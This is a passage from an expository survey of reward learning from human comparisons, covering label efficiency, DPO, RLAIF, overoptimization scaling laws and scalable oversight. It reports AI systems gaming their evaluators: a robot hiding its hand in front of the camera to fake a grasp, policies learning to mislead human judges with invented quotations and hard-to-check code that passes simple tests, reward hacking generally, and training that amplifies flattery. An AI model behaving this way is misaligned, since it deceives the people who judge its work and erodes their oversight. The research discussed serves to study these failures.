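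Filtering labels after people had made them didn't help either. In 2020, leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the others did not make the reward model more accurate, and leaving out low-confidence answers made it worse. The discarded labels were noisier than the rest but still carried information, and discarding them saved no labour because people had already made them.

*PEBBLE*, the 2021 method that rescored stored experience, first let its agent explore without any reward and look for situations unlike those it had already seen. The first clips that people compared therefore showed a range of behaviour, whereas the 2017 labelers had watched an untrained robot twitch. PEBBLE also used each step of experience many times, and it taught Hopper a backflip from 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Both backflips were shown on video without a score, so they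 may not be equally good, but the difference in comparisons is too large to dismiss. Most of the gain probably came from better learning between questions, since the questions were of the same kind.

### Asking for more than a choice

A comparison is quick to make, but it doesn't tell the model what was wrong with the worse text. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, asked for written comments instead, on the same task of summarizing Reddit posts. They used 100 posts and proceeded in four steps:

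1. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, wrote a summary of each post.
2. A person wrote feedback on how to improve it.
3. InstructGPT received the post, the summary and the feedback, and wrote 20 revised versions. A program kept the version whose meaning was closest to the feedback, as measured by a network that turns texts into lists of numbers. The feedback often described what a good summary would contain, so similarity was a reasonable sign that the revision had followed it.
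4. The team fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on the 100 revised summaries.

Human judges preferred the resulting model's summaries of 100 new posts to those the Reddit users had written 51 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The abstract describes this as "roughly human-level summarization ability" from only 100 samples of feedback. OpenAI had collected nearly 65,000 comparisons for the same task two years earlier.

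Most of that difference has other explanations. The model was 26 times as large as OpenAI's larger summarizer of 2020. InstructGPT, which had itself learned from a large number of human comparisons, wrote the first drafts and the revisions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the unrevised drafts gave a win rate of 44 per cent, so the written feedback added about 7 points, and the standard errors are too large to rule out chance. When judges compared the two fine-tuned models directly, they preferred the one trained on revisions 57 per cent of the time, again with a standard error of 5 points. That model's overall win rate, about 51 per cent, is also well short of the 70 per cent that OpenAI reported for its larger policy, though the judges and posts were different.

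The evidence that the models used the feedback is stronger. The chosen revision addressed at least one point in the feedback 72 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for revisions InstructGPT wrote without seeing the feedback. Judges preferred the chosen revisions to the first drafts in 67 per cent of cases.

This ability depended on model size. In a separate test, Scheurer and colleagues told models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The two largest models, each with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 36 and 39 per cent of the time, while no smaller model got above 9 per cent. The 2019 team had already suggested asking labelers to describe a problem or propose a correction, but the models of that year were probably too small to use the answers.

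### From one task to a general assistant

The number of labels rose after 2020 because companies wanted models that could respond to any request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports rankings for about 33,000 prompts, collected for InstructGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so one prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, and the labeler had to read the prompt only once.

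The labelers therefore read between 132,000 and 297,000 answers, and the policy wrote 256,000 during reinforcement learning. By the measure used for the earlier experiments, the share is between 52 and 116 per cent, so the labelers may have read more answers than the policy wrote while learning from the reward model. OpenAI's labelers also wrote about 13,000 example answers for the supervised stage.

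Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that Meta had collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its chat models, roughly 22 times as many as OpenAI had used for summaries in 2020.

The 2017 argument for a reward model no longer applies at this scale. An Atari agent plays for 926 hours, more than anyone can watch, so the reward model was needed to replace hundreds of hours of watching with five. A language model that starts out competent produces little enough text that a large company could afford to have people read it all. Saving hundreds of hours of human review is no longer the reward model's main purpose, but it is still useful because it scores text immediately and can be used to train a new policy without new labels.

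### Training without a reward model

If people can read about as much text as the policy needs, the policy might as well learn from their comparisons directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty. With $Z(x)$ for the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the formula is

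$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and that reward can be read off from how far the policy has moved from the original model. $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, because it is a sum over all possible texts. But Bradley and Terry's model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. If the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

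$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has made the preferred text twice as likely as before and the other text half as likely. The difference in implied reward is $0.1 \times \ln 4 = 0.14$, which gives the labeler's choice a predicted probability of 53 per cent. The loss is still high, so training continues to raise the likelihood of the preferred text relative to the other.

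DPO removes the separate reward model and the stage in which the policy generates up to 2 million texts. This saves computation and simplifies training, but it doesn't save any labels. In the basic version, the policy learns only from texts that a labeler has compared. Christiano's team had built a reward model so that the policy could also learn from output nobody had judged, and basic DPO gives up that advantage.

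Surprisingly, training PPO on summaries that no human had judged did not make it better than DPO at summarizing Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues reported that GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent of the time.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explained why one might expect this. A reward model contains no information beyond what was in the labels. Under ideal conditions, when every reward the reward model can represent corresponds to a policy the policy network can represent, the two routes should lead to the same policy. In their experiments, which also used the Reddit summaries, training on fresh outputs scored by a reward model still usually did better.

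A reward model may save human labels because judging is often simpler than writing. A few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn to recognise a good summary, but not enough to learn directly how to write one. The policy can then learn to write by practising against the reward model. If this explanation is right, the number of labels saved depends on the task. The gap between judging and doing is very wide on Atari, where it is easy to see whether the ball has passed the paddle but hard to play well. It is narrower for a short summary, which may be why studies of the same data disagree about which method is better.

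### Replacing the labeler

The remaining way to reduce human labour is to have a language model make the comparisons. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tried this on the Reddit summaries. A large language model read a post and two summaries and chose the better summary. They trained a reward model on these choices, as they would have on a person's, and then trained a policy on the reward model's scores.

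Human judges preferred summaries from the policy trained on a model's comparisons to those of a supervised model 71 per cent of the time. A policy trained on human comparisons beat the same supervised model 73 per cent of the time, and judges had no preference between the two policies. For this task, the model-generated comparisons were about as useful as the human ones, which took OpenAI's labelers thousands of hours.

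But the experiment benefited from that earlier work. By 2023, people had spent years defining what a good summary is, and the language model could apply their definition because someone had written it into the prompt. The researchers also needed the human labels to check the model's output.

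## How far a policy can be trained against a reward model

By 2020, researchers had seen both Atari agents and summarization models get worse when trained against a fixed reward model, even as predicted reward kept rising. Stiennon and colleagues had plotted summary quality against the amount of optimization for one reward model, but each point required people to judge summaries. This made it too expensive to find out how far policies can generally be optimized against reward models before quality falls, and whether more labels would help.

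Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost by taking people out of the experiment.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the same task as InstructGPT, in which the policy responds to written instructions of many kinds. They used InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, preferring the one it scored higher in each pair. They trained much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against a small reward model and recorded the gold model's scores for the same responses. The 2017 experiments with synthetic labels had a similar design, with the game's own score in place of the gold model.

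The team optimized either by best-of-$n$, keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, or by reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a reward model of 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 responses was "A sponge", and the highest-scoring of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores for a single prompt are noisy, but averaged over many prompts they form smooth curves that rise and then fall.

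### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy in nats. They found that these formulas fit the average gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The starting policy has $R = 0$, and one unit of $R$ is a standard deviation of the gold scores. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both are fitted separately for each method and each reward model.

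Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$ (values chosen for illustration). The gold score peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} = 2.5, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta} = 1.25.$$

A distance of 2.5 is 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Selecting from more responses than that makes the result worse. If a better reward model halves $\beta$, the peak's height doubles to 2.5, but the peak moves to 25 nats, and reaching it by selection would take about 200 billion responses.

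For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta d^*$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is 1.79, at about 20 nats.

The team found the formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit best, rather than deriving them from theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-$n$ formula, which the researchers settled on with data up to $n = 1{,}000$, went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

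Reinforcement learning moved the policy many more nats from its starting point than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the two methods had equal scores from the small reward model, they looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fit well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well, so the logarithm may not matter much.

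### Why a higher score can mean a worse response

Part of the gap between predicted and real quality is ordinary selection of noise. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random error, the highest-scoring responses are partly good and partly lucky. When quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the share of any rise in score that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

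With equal variances, half of the improvement in the predicted score is real. The score is therefore too optimistic, but real quality still rises whenever the score does, so this effect can't explain a decline in real quality.

Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the policy producing text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may have learned to always score longer answers higher, and a policy optimized against it will keep adding words after they stop helping. Under this interpretation, which they did not test separately, noise lowers $\alpha$ and unfamiliar text produces $\beta$.

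### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger reward models led to a higher peak gold score. In reinforcement learning, the team could use the same $\alpha$ for every reward model size, while $\beta$ fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The team tried only two policy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but it overoptimized by about the same amount, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

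With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing, which gives a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Adding labels helped more than training longer on the same ones. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

This minimum is probably specific to the task. A reward model for all kinds of instructions has more to learn than one for a simulated robot, for which 700 comparisons were enough in 2017. The team also warned that larger models had needed fewer labels in some of OpenAI's other internal work. Beyond the minimum, more labels improved gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the team found no simple formula for the effect.

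Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They model the policy's task as choosing among responses whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two things limit the average gain. A policy within $K$ nats of its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the policy knows nothing about the quality of any others. If a fraction $p$ of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is also at most

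$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}.$$

The smaller limit applies, so moving further than about $\ln(pM)$ nats from the starting policy brings no benefit and gives the reward model's errors more influence. The second limit grows slowly. With $p = 1$, doubling the number of comparisons from 60,000 to 120,000 raises it by 3 per cent.

To test this, the team had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They trained small reward models on the labels and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in $M$. Such a close fit from 600 labels upwards makes a minimum near 2,000 unlikely. A curve in $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, though the difference was statistically significant for the two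 larger reward models. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

More labels help, with steeply diminishing returns, but it is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the labels themselves. Every prompt supplied 300 pairs, so the 600 comparisons came from two prompts and the 300,000 from a thousand. A reward model trained on a thousand prompts should do better on new ones even with the same number of labels. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy.

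### The gold model's own mistakes

Both teams used a learned network as the ground truth. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 responses said that a pothole is "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored this 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so an experiment of this kind counts the pothole answer as an improvement.

If a small reward model and the gold model share a mistake, the policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that reward models may have a lot in common, and all of theirs had the same architecture. With human judges, the decline could therefore begin earlier than the formulas suggest.

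The design also does not cover the difference between what labelers choose and what people want, such as the labelers' preference for copied summaries in 2019. The authors added that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for policies that can. The curve that OpenAI measured with human judges in 2020 also rose and then fell, which supports the method.

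### Fresh labels

If the policy fails because it reaches text that the reward model has never seen, labeling that text should help. Gao and colleagues calculated how much a run of length $d$ would gain from being split into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each. Assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up, the split raises the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$. In the example above, a second round would add 1.24 to the peak of 1.79, and each further round would add less than the one before.

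Wolf and colleagues tested repeated labeling on a small scale, with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 million and a gold model of 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected labels for the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions and trained a new reward model. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy had moved about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds.

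The team got the best results by training each reward model on all the labels collected so far, as OpenAI had done for summaries. Having four times as many labels could explain this, but a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 also did far better than the first one, which had the same number. This is good evidence that it matters which responses people label. In 2018, researchers had credited fresh labels with protecting Atari agents but had no control experiment, and this comparison provides part of the missing evidence.

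### The KL penalty and early stopping

A researcher can limit how far the policy moves instead of improving the reward model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026, while many other techniques of this kind were used in one version of a model and dropped from the next.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with a strong penalty, a weak one or none. The small reward model's score was higher with the penalty, so the gap between predicted and real quality was wider. They cautioned that these results could depend on their settings.

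*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) appears to report the opposite, since policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The two results are compatible, because when both policies train for the same time, the one without a penalty may pass its peak while the one with a penalty stays close to its own. Someone who knew when to stop training could then do without the penalty.

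A penalty can also be too strong. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports experiments on creative writing that varied the penalty's strength by a factor of 50, and the weakest penalty gave the best results. Because no weaker penalty was tested, the experiments do not show how weak a penalty can be before it becomes harmful.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty reward can do, but the policy still optimizes that reward.

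Stopping early requires knowing where the peak is, and the number of training steps needed to reach it varies. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes on the same reward model, the largest peaked after about 130 steps, the next after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run at 460. In all these studies, researchers used a gold model to find the peak. Without one, people have to judge the policy's output at intervals, as OpenAI's labelers did in 2020.

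Stopping training too late can do lasting harm. Wolf and colleagues tried starting each round from the previous round's policy instead of the supervised model. Policies that had overoptimized did not recover, even with a better reward model, and in the third and fourth rounds their average gold score never rose above zero. Mixing the old policy's weights with its starting weights helped somewhat, but the worst runs still did not recover.

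### Several reward models

Disagreement between reward models can also be a sign that their scores are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues averaged three models in 2017, but an average can still be high when two models score a response very high and the third scores it very low. More cautious rules take the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all of these are versions of one formula. If the reward $r$ is uncertain, a cautious policy should use

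$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible rewards and $\beta$ is now the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose three models score a response 2, 2 and −1. Their average is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a reward of almost exactly 0, so the one bad score cancels the two good ones. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the average, and as it shrinks, the result approaches the lowest score, −1. Stopping after the first correction to the average gives the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the penalty for disagreement.

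The formula shows what each rule assumes, but it can't correct errors that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose earlier work Wolf's team cites, had concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and did no better than with the latest one alone. When they used models with 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, averaging and taking the lowest score both came close to the best method. Their models had learned from different policies' responses, so these experiments don't quite test the usual ensemble, whose members share their data.

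Running several models also takes more computing. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, either by having the models share most of a network and differ only in their final layers, or by averaging the models' weights into a single model.

The most impressive figures come from the simplest tasks. In small grid worlds, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward hacking when the program reduced uncertain rewards. For language models, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* reports that a policy trained against a reward model that had been trained to be cautious could move far from its starting point without a KL penalty and still perform well.

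### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Rahtz noticed in 2018 that a reward model could agree well with labels it hadn't seen, which is a natural test for choosing one, and still fail to train an agent. Razin, Wang and colleagues gave one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025).

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. If a model ranks a policy's likely responses perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues proved that as the variance of these scores falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

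Rescaling all the scores doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to good and bad text that the policy never writes, but nearly equal scores to good and bad text that it does write. The same reward model can therefore train one policy well and another very slowly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the team sometimes got better results from a learned reward than from the true one when the learned reward spread the responses' scores further apart. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar effect on the robot tasks in 2017.

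Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model, both language models that read two stories and picked the better one. One kind answered immediately, and the other first wrote out its reasoning. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, had learned from votes on stories posted to Reddit. On pairs of human-written stories, the models that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But in training, the models that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Their average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of the time.

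The mismatch also appeared within a single training run, where a reasoning model, when it was 79.2 per cent accurate, trained a better policy than it did later at 82.3 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the gold model, which also answered without reasoning and may have been biased towards policies trained with similar models. When the team used another language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose only 42 of the stories from policies trained with reward models that answered without reasoning. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference in results.

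A reward model's size predicted how good a policy it would train more reliably than its accuracy did. Among the reward models that answered immediately, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, trained the best 4-billion-parameter policy. This agrees with the 2022 finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization.

Accuracy is more useful for best-of-$n$, where only the ranking matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that its accuracy scores strongly predicted best-of-$n$ results across 113 models. Reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of language models. This fits Razin's conclusion that judging a reward model requires knowing which policy it will train.

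### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a learned reward because a program can check the result, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Such a program doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point, though it covers only what its author thought to check.

Researchers training language models to reason have used this freedom to drop the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved reasoning using only PPO and rule-based rewards. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty when training a model to write long chains of reasoning, and argued that training need not prevent large changes that improved the reasoning.

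Creative writing has no such rule, so Raychev and colleagues used learned judges throughout. In one experiment, the policy that the gold model rated higher began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line.

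## Whether comparisons convey what people want when the task is hard to judge

In the experiments of 2017 to 2020, people took between a few seconds and about two minutes to make each comparison, and all the information they needed was on the screen. They could see in a clip whether a submarine had hit a fish, or check a summary against the original post. People can evidently teach a goal through comparisons when they can recognise success by looking. The experiments provide little evidence about goals where success can't be seen (a program without security holes), comes months later (good medical advice) or depends on who is asked.

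The experiments dealt with delayed success only by accident, in the "reward pits" of 2018. The issue arose there because a clip of less than two seconds couldn't show whether an Atari agent would reach the place it seemed to be heading for.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that on video it only appeared to be holding the object.

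More labels of the same kind would not have corrected this. Suppose a real grasp and a fake one look the same on video. Labelers comparing the two will call it a tie or choose at random, and they will prefer either one to a plainly empty hand. A reward model that learns their choices perfectly therefore gives both grasps the same score. Ten times as many labels would only bring the model closer to the labelers' mistaken judgement, and a majority vote wouldn't help, since everyone watches the same video. If covering the object is easier than picking it up, training will usually produce the fake first.

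Fresh labels could close loopholes in the Atari games because the program that supplied them read the game's score. For the robot, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for people to judge depth. But this kind of repair works only after somebody has noticed the problem and thought of a better view. OpenAI concluded in its announcement that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

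### Training systems to help the judge

Two proposals from 2018 would use trained models to help people supervise tasks that are hard to judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people train helpers on tasks they can judge, use those helpers to judge a harder task, and repeat the process with still harder tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a model helps a person answer a question. The person splits the question into easier ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper in the next round.

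For example, few people can judge a long report on how to limit climate change. But the report depends on a list of promising measures, and the list depends on answers a person could check, such as how effective reducing food waste is.

Both proposals assume that a hard task splits into parts that people can judge, and that good answers to the parts are enough to judge the whole. Christiano's team had tried amplification only on simple algorithmic tasks, so in 2018 there was little evidence that either assumption held for the kind of work people want done.

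### Summarizing books that the labelers had not read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, put the idea to its first large test. Several of them had worked on the Reddit summaries, and they now trained GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters to summarize novels. These averaged more than 100,000 words, while the models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The procedure had three steps:

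1. A program cuts the book into passages. The model summarizes each one, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
2. The program joins neighbouring summaries, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarizes the result.
3. Step 2 repeats until one summary of the whole book remains.

Each summary was a fifth to a tenth as long as its input. Labelers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, as in 2020, but they judged each summary only against the text the model had received at that step, so they never had to read the book. The team estimated that labels from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

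People had to read the books to judge the final summaries. The team chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for the models to have trained on them. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5. The labelers' summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average. The 175-billion-parameter models trained on comparisons clearly beat the one trained only on written examples.

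The summaries of whole books scored much lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes accumulate as the model summarizes its own summaries. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The model summarized this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. A labeler who sees only the passage might well accept the mistake, and one who judges the next step would see marriage in the input and prefer a summary that repeats it. As with the robot, each judgement may be reasonable given what the person can see.

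The method also misses what a book conveys only through scattered details, such as a slowly building resentment, because each detail is too small to appear in a chapter summary. Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Training at the higher levels, where such problems might be fixed, was difficult. Models trained only on one group of passages from the start of each book and the summary that joins them did about as well as models trained on every level. The team's last large model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

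The project also tested whether labelers' time was better spent comparing summaries or writing them, a test that was missing in 2020. The same trained labelers did both, so this was a fairer test than Raghavendra's later study. Wu's team ran it on single passages with the smaller model. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries, and training on 10,000 of each worked clearly better than training on 20,000 written summaries. A comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary, so each mixture needed about two thirds of the labelers' time that written summaries alone did. Comparisons were therefore the better use of time once the model had learned the basics from written examples.

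The result is encouraging but limited as a test of assisted judgement. Splitting the task made it practical to collect labels for long books, and the models learned something useful from them. But people can judge a book summary without help if they take the time to read the book, which is how the team found that the summaries fell short.

### Convincing a judge who is short of time

A policy that earns reward by satisfying people can improve in two ways. It can do the task better, or it can make its failures harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the second. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method in language models.)

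In one task, the policy answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The team trained it against two reward models in turn, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. In the second task, the policy wrote short programs. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded a program for passing the two simplest available tests. It chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

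Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how their judgements of 250 questions per task changed after the policy was trained with reinforcement learning. The share of wrong outputs they accepted covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

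| Task and reward | Rise in outputs accepted | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies hardly became more accurate, but their wrong outputs became much more convincing. The evaluators tried just as hard after training. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, 558 seconds compared with 540. The trained policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included plausible but invented quotations and statistics. Its programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and often passed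 every test the evaluator thought of. One of these programs passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests. The earlier policy's attempt passed 58 per cent, but its error was easier to find.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the policy had trained on stories cut off after 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the examples, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough of the story to answer the question. Neither reward model received the story. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't check its answers, so they could only reward persuasive arguments. In reruns of the experiment, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

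The three researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full stories, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts therefore can't fully explain the original result. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

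Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators also lack the time to check a long text. But the paper doesn't mention the limits, and it presents the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The measurements on people are therefore still valid, but they support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. When a reward can't depend on whether an answer is true, a policy can learn to be convincing, and answers that the reward model scores highly can also convince people who have the story in front of them. A judge without the story lacks information needed to evaluate the answer, like a judge watching through a camera that doesn't show depth. Labelers sometimes lack such information, but neither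 paper shows how often. The rerun suggests that a policy that can earn reward by giving correct answers may well learn to give them.

### From a slight preference to constant flattery

Labelers sometimes see clearly what they are choosing but prefer it for the wrong reason. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training against reward models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement with the user.

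A slight preference of this kind can have a large effect, as the formulas of 2019 and 2020 show. Suppose two responses are equally good except that one flatters the user, and labelers pick the flattering one 55 per cent of the time. Bradley and Terry's model then gives it a lead of $\ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, as in the 2020 experiments, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of the flattering response by

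$$e^{0.20/0.05} \approx 55.$$

If the starting model wrote the two responses equally often, this policy would flatter 98 per cent of the time. Actual training stops short of the best possible policy, so the shift would be smaller but in the same direction. The reward model in this example correctly predicts that labelers are nearly indifferent, but training turns their slight preference into a strong tendency to flatter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) studies the conditions under which a bias in the comparisons skews the reward and then changes the model's behaviour, and a way to reduce the effect.

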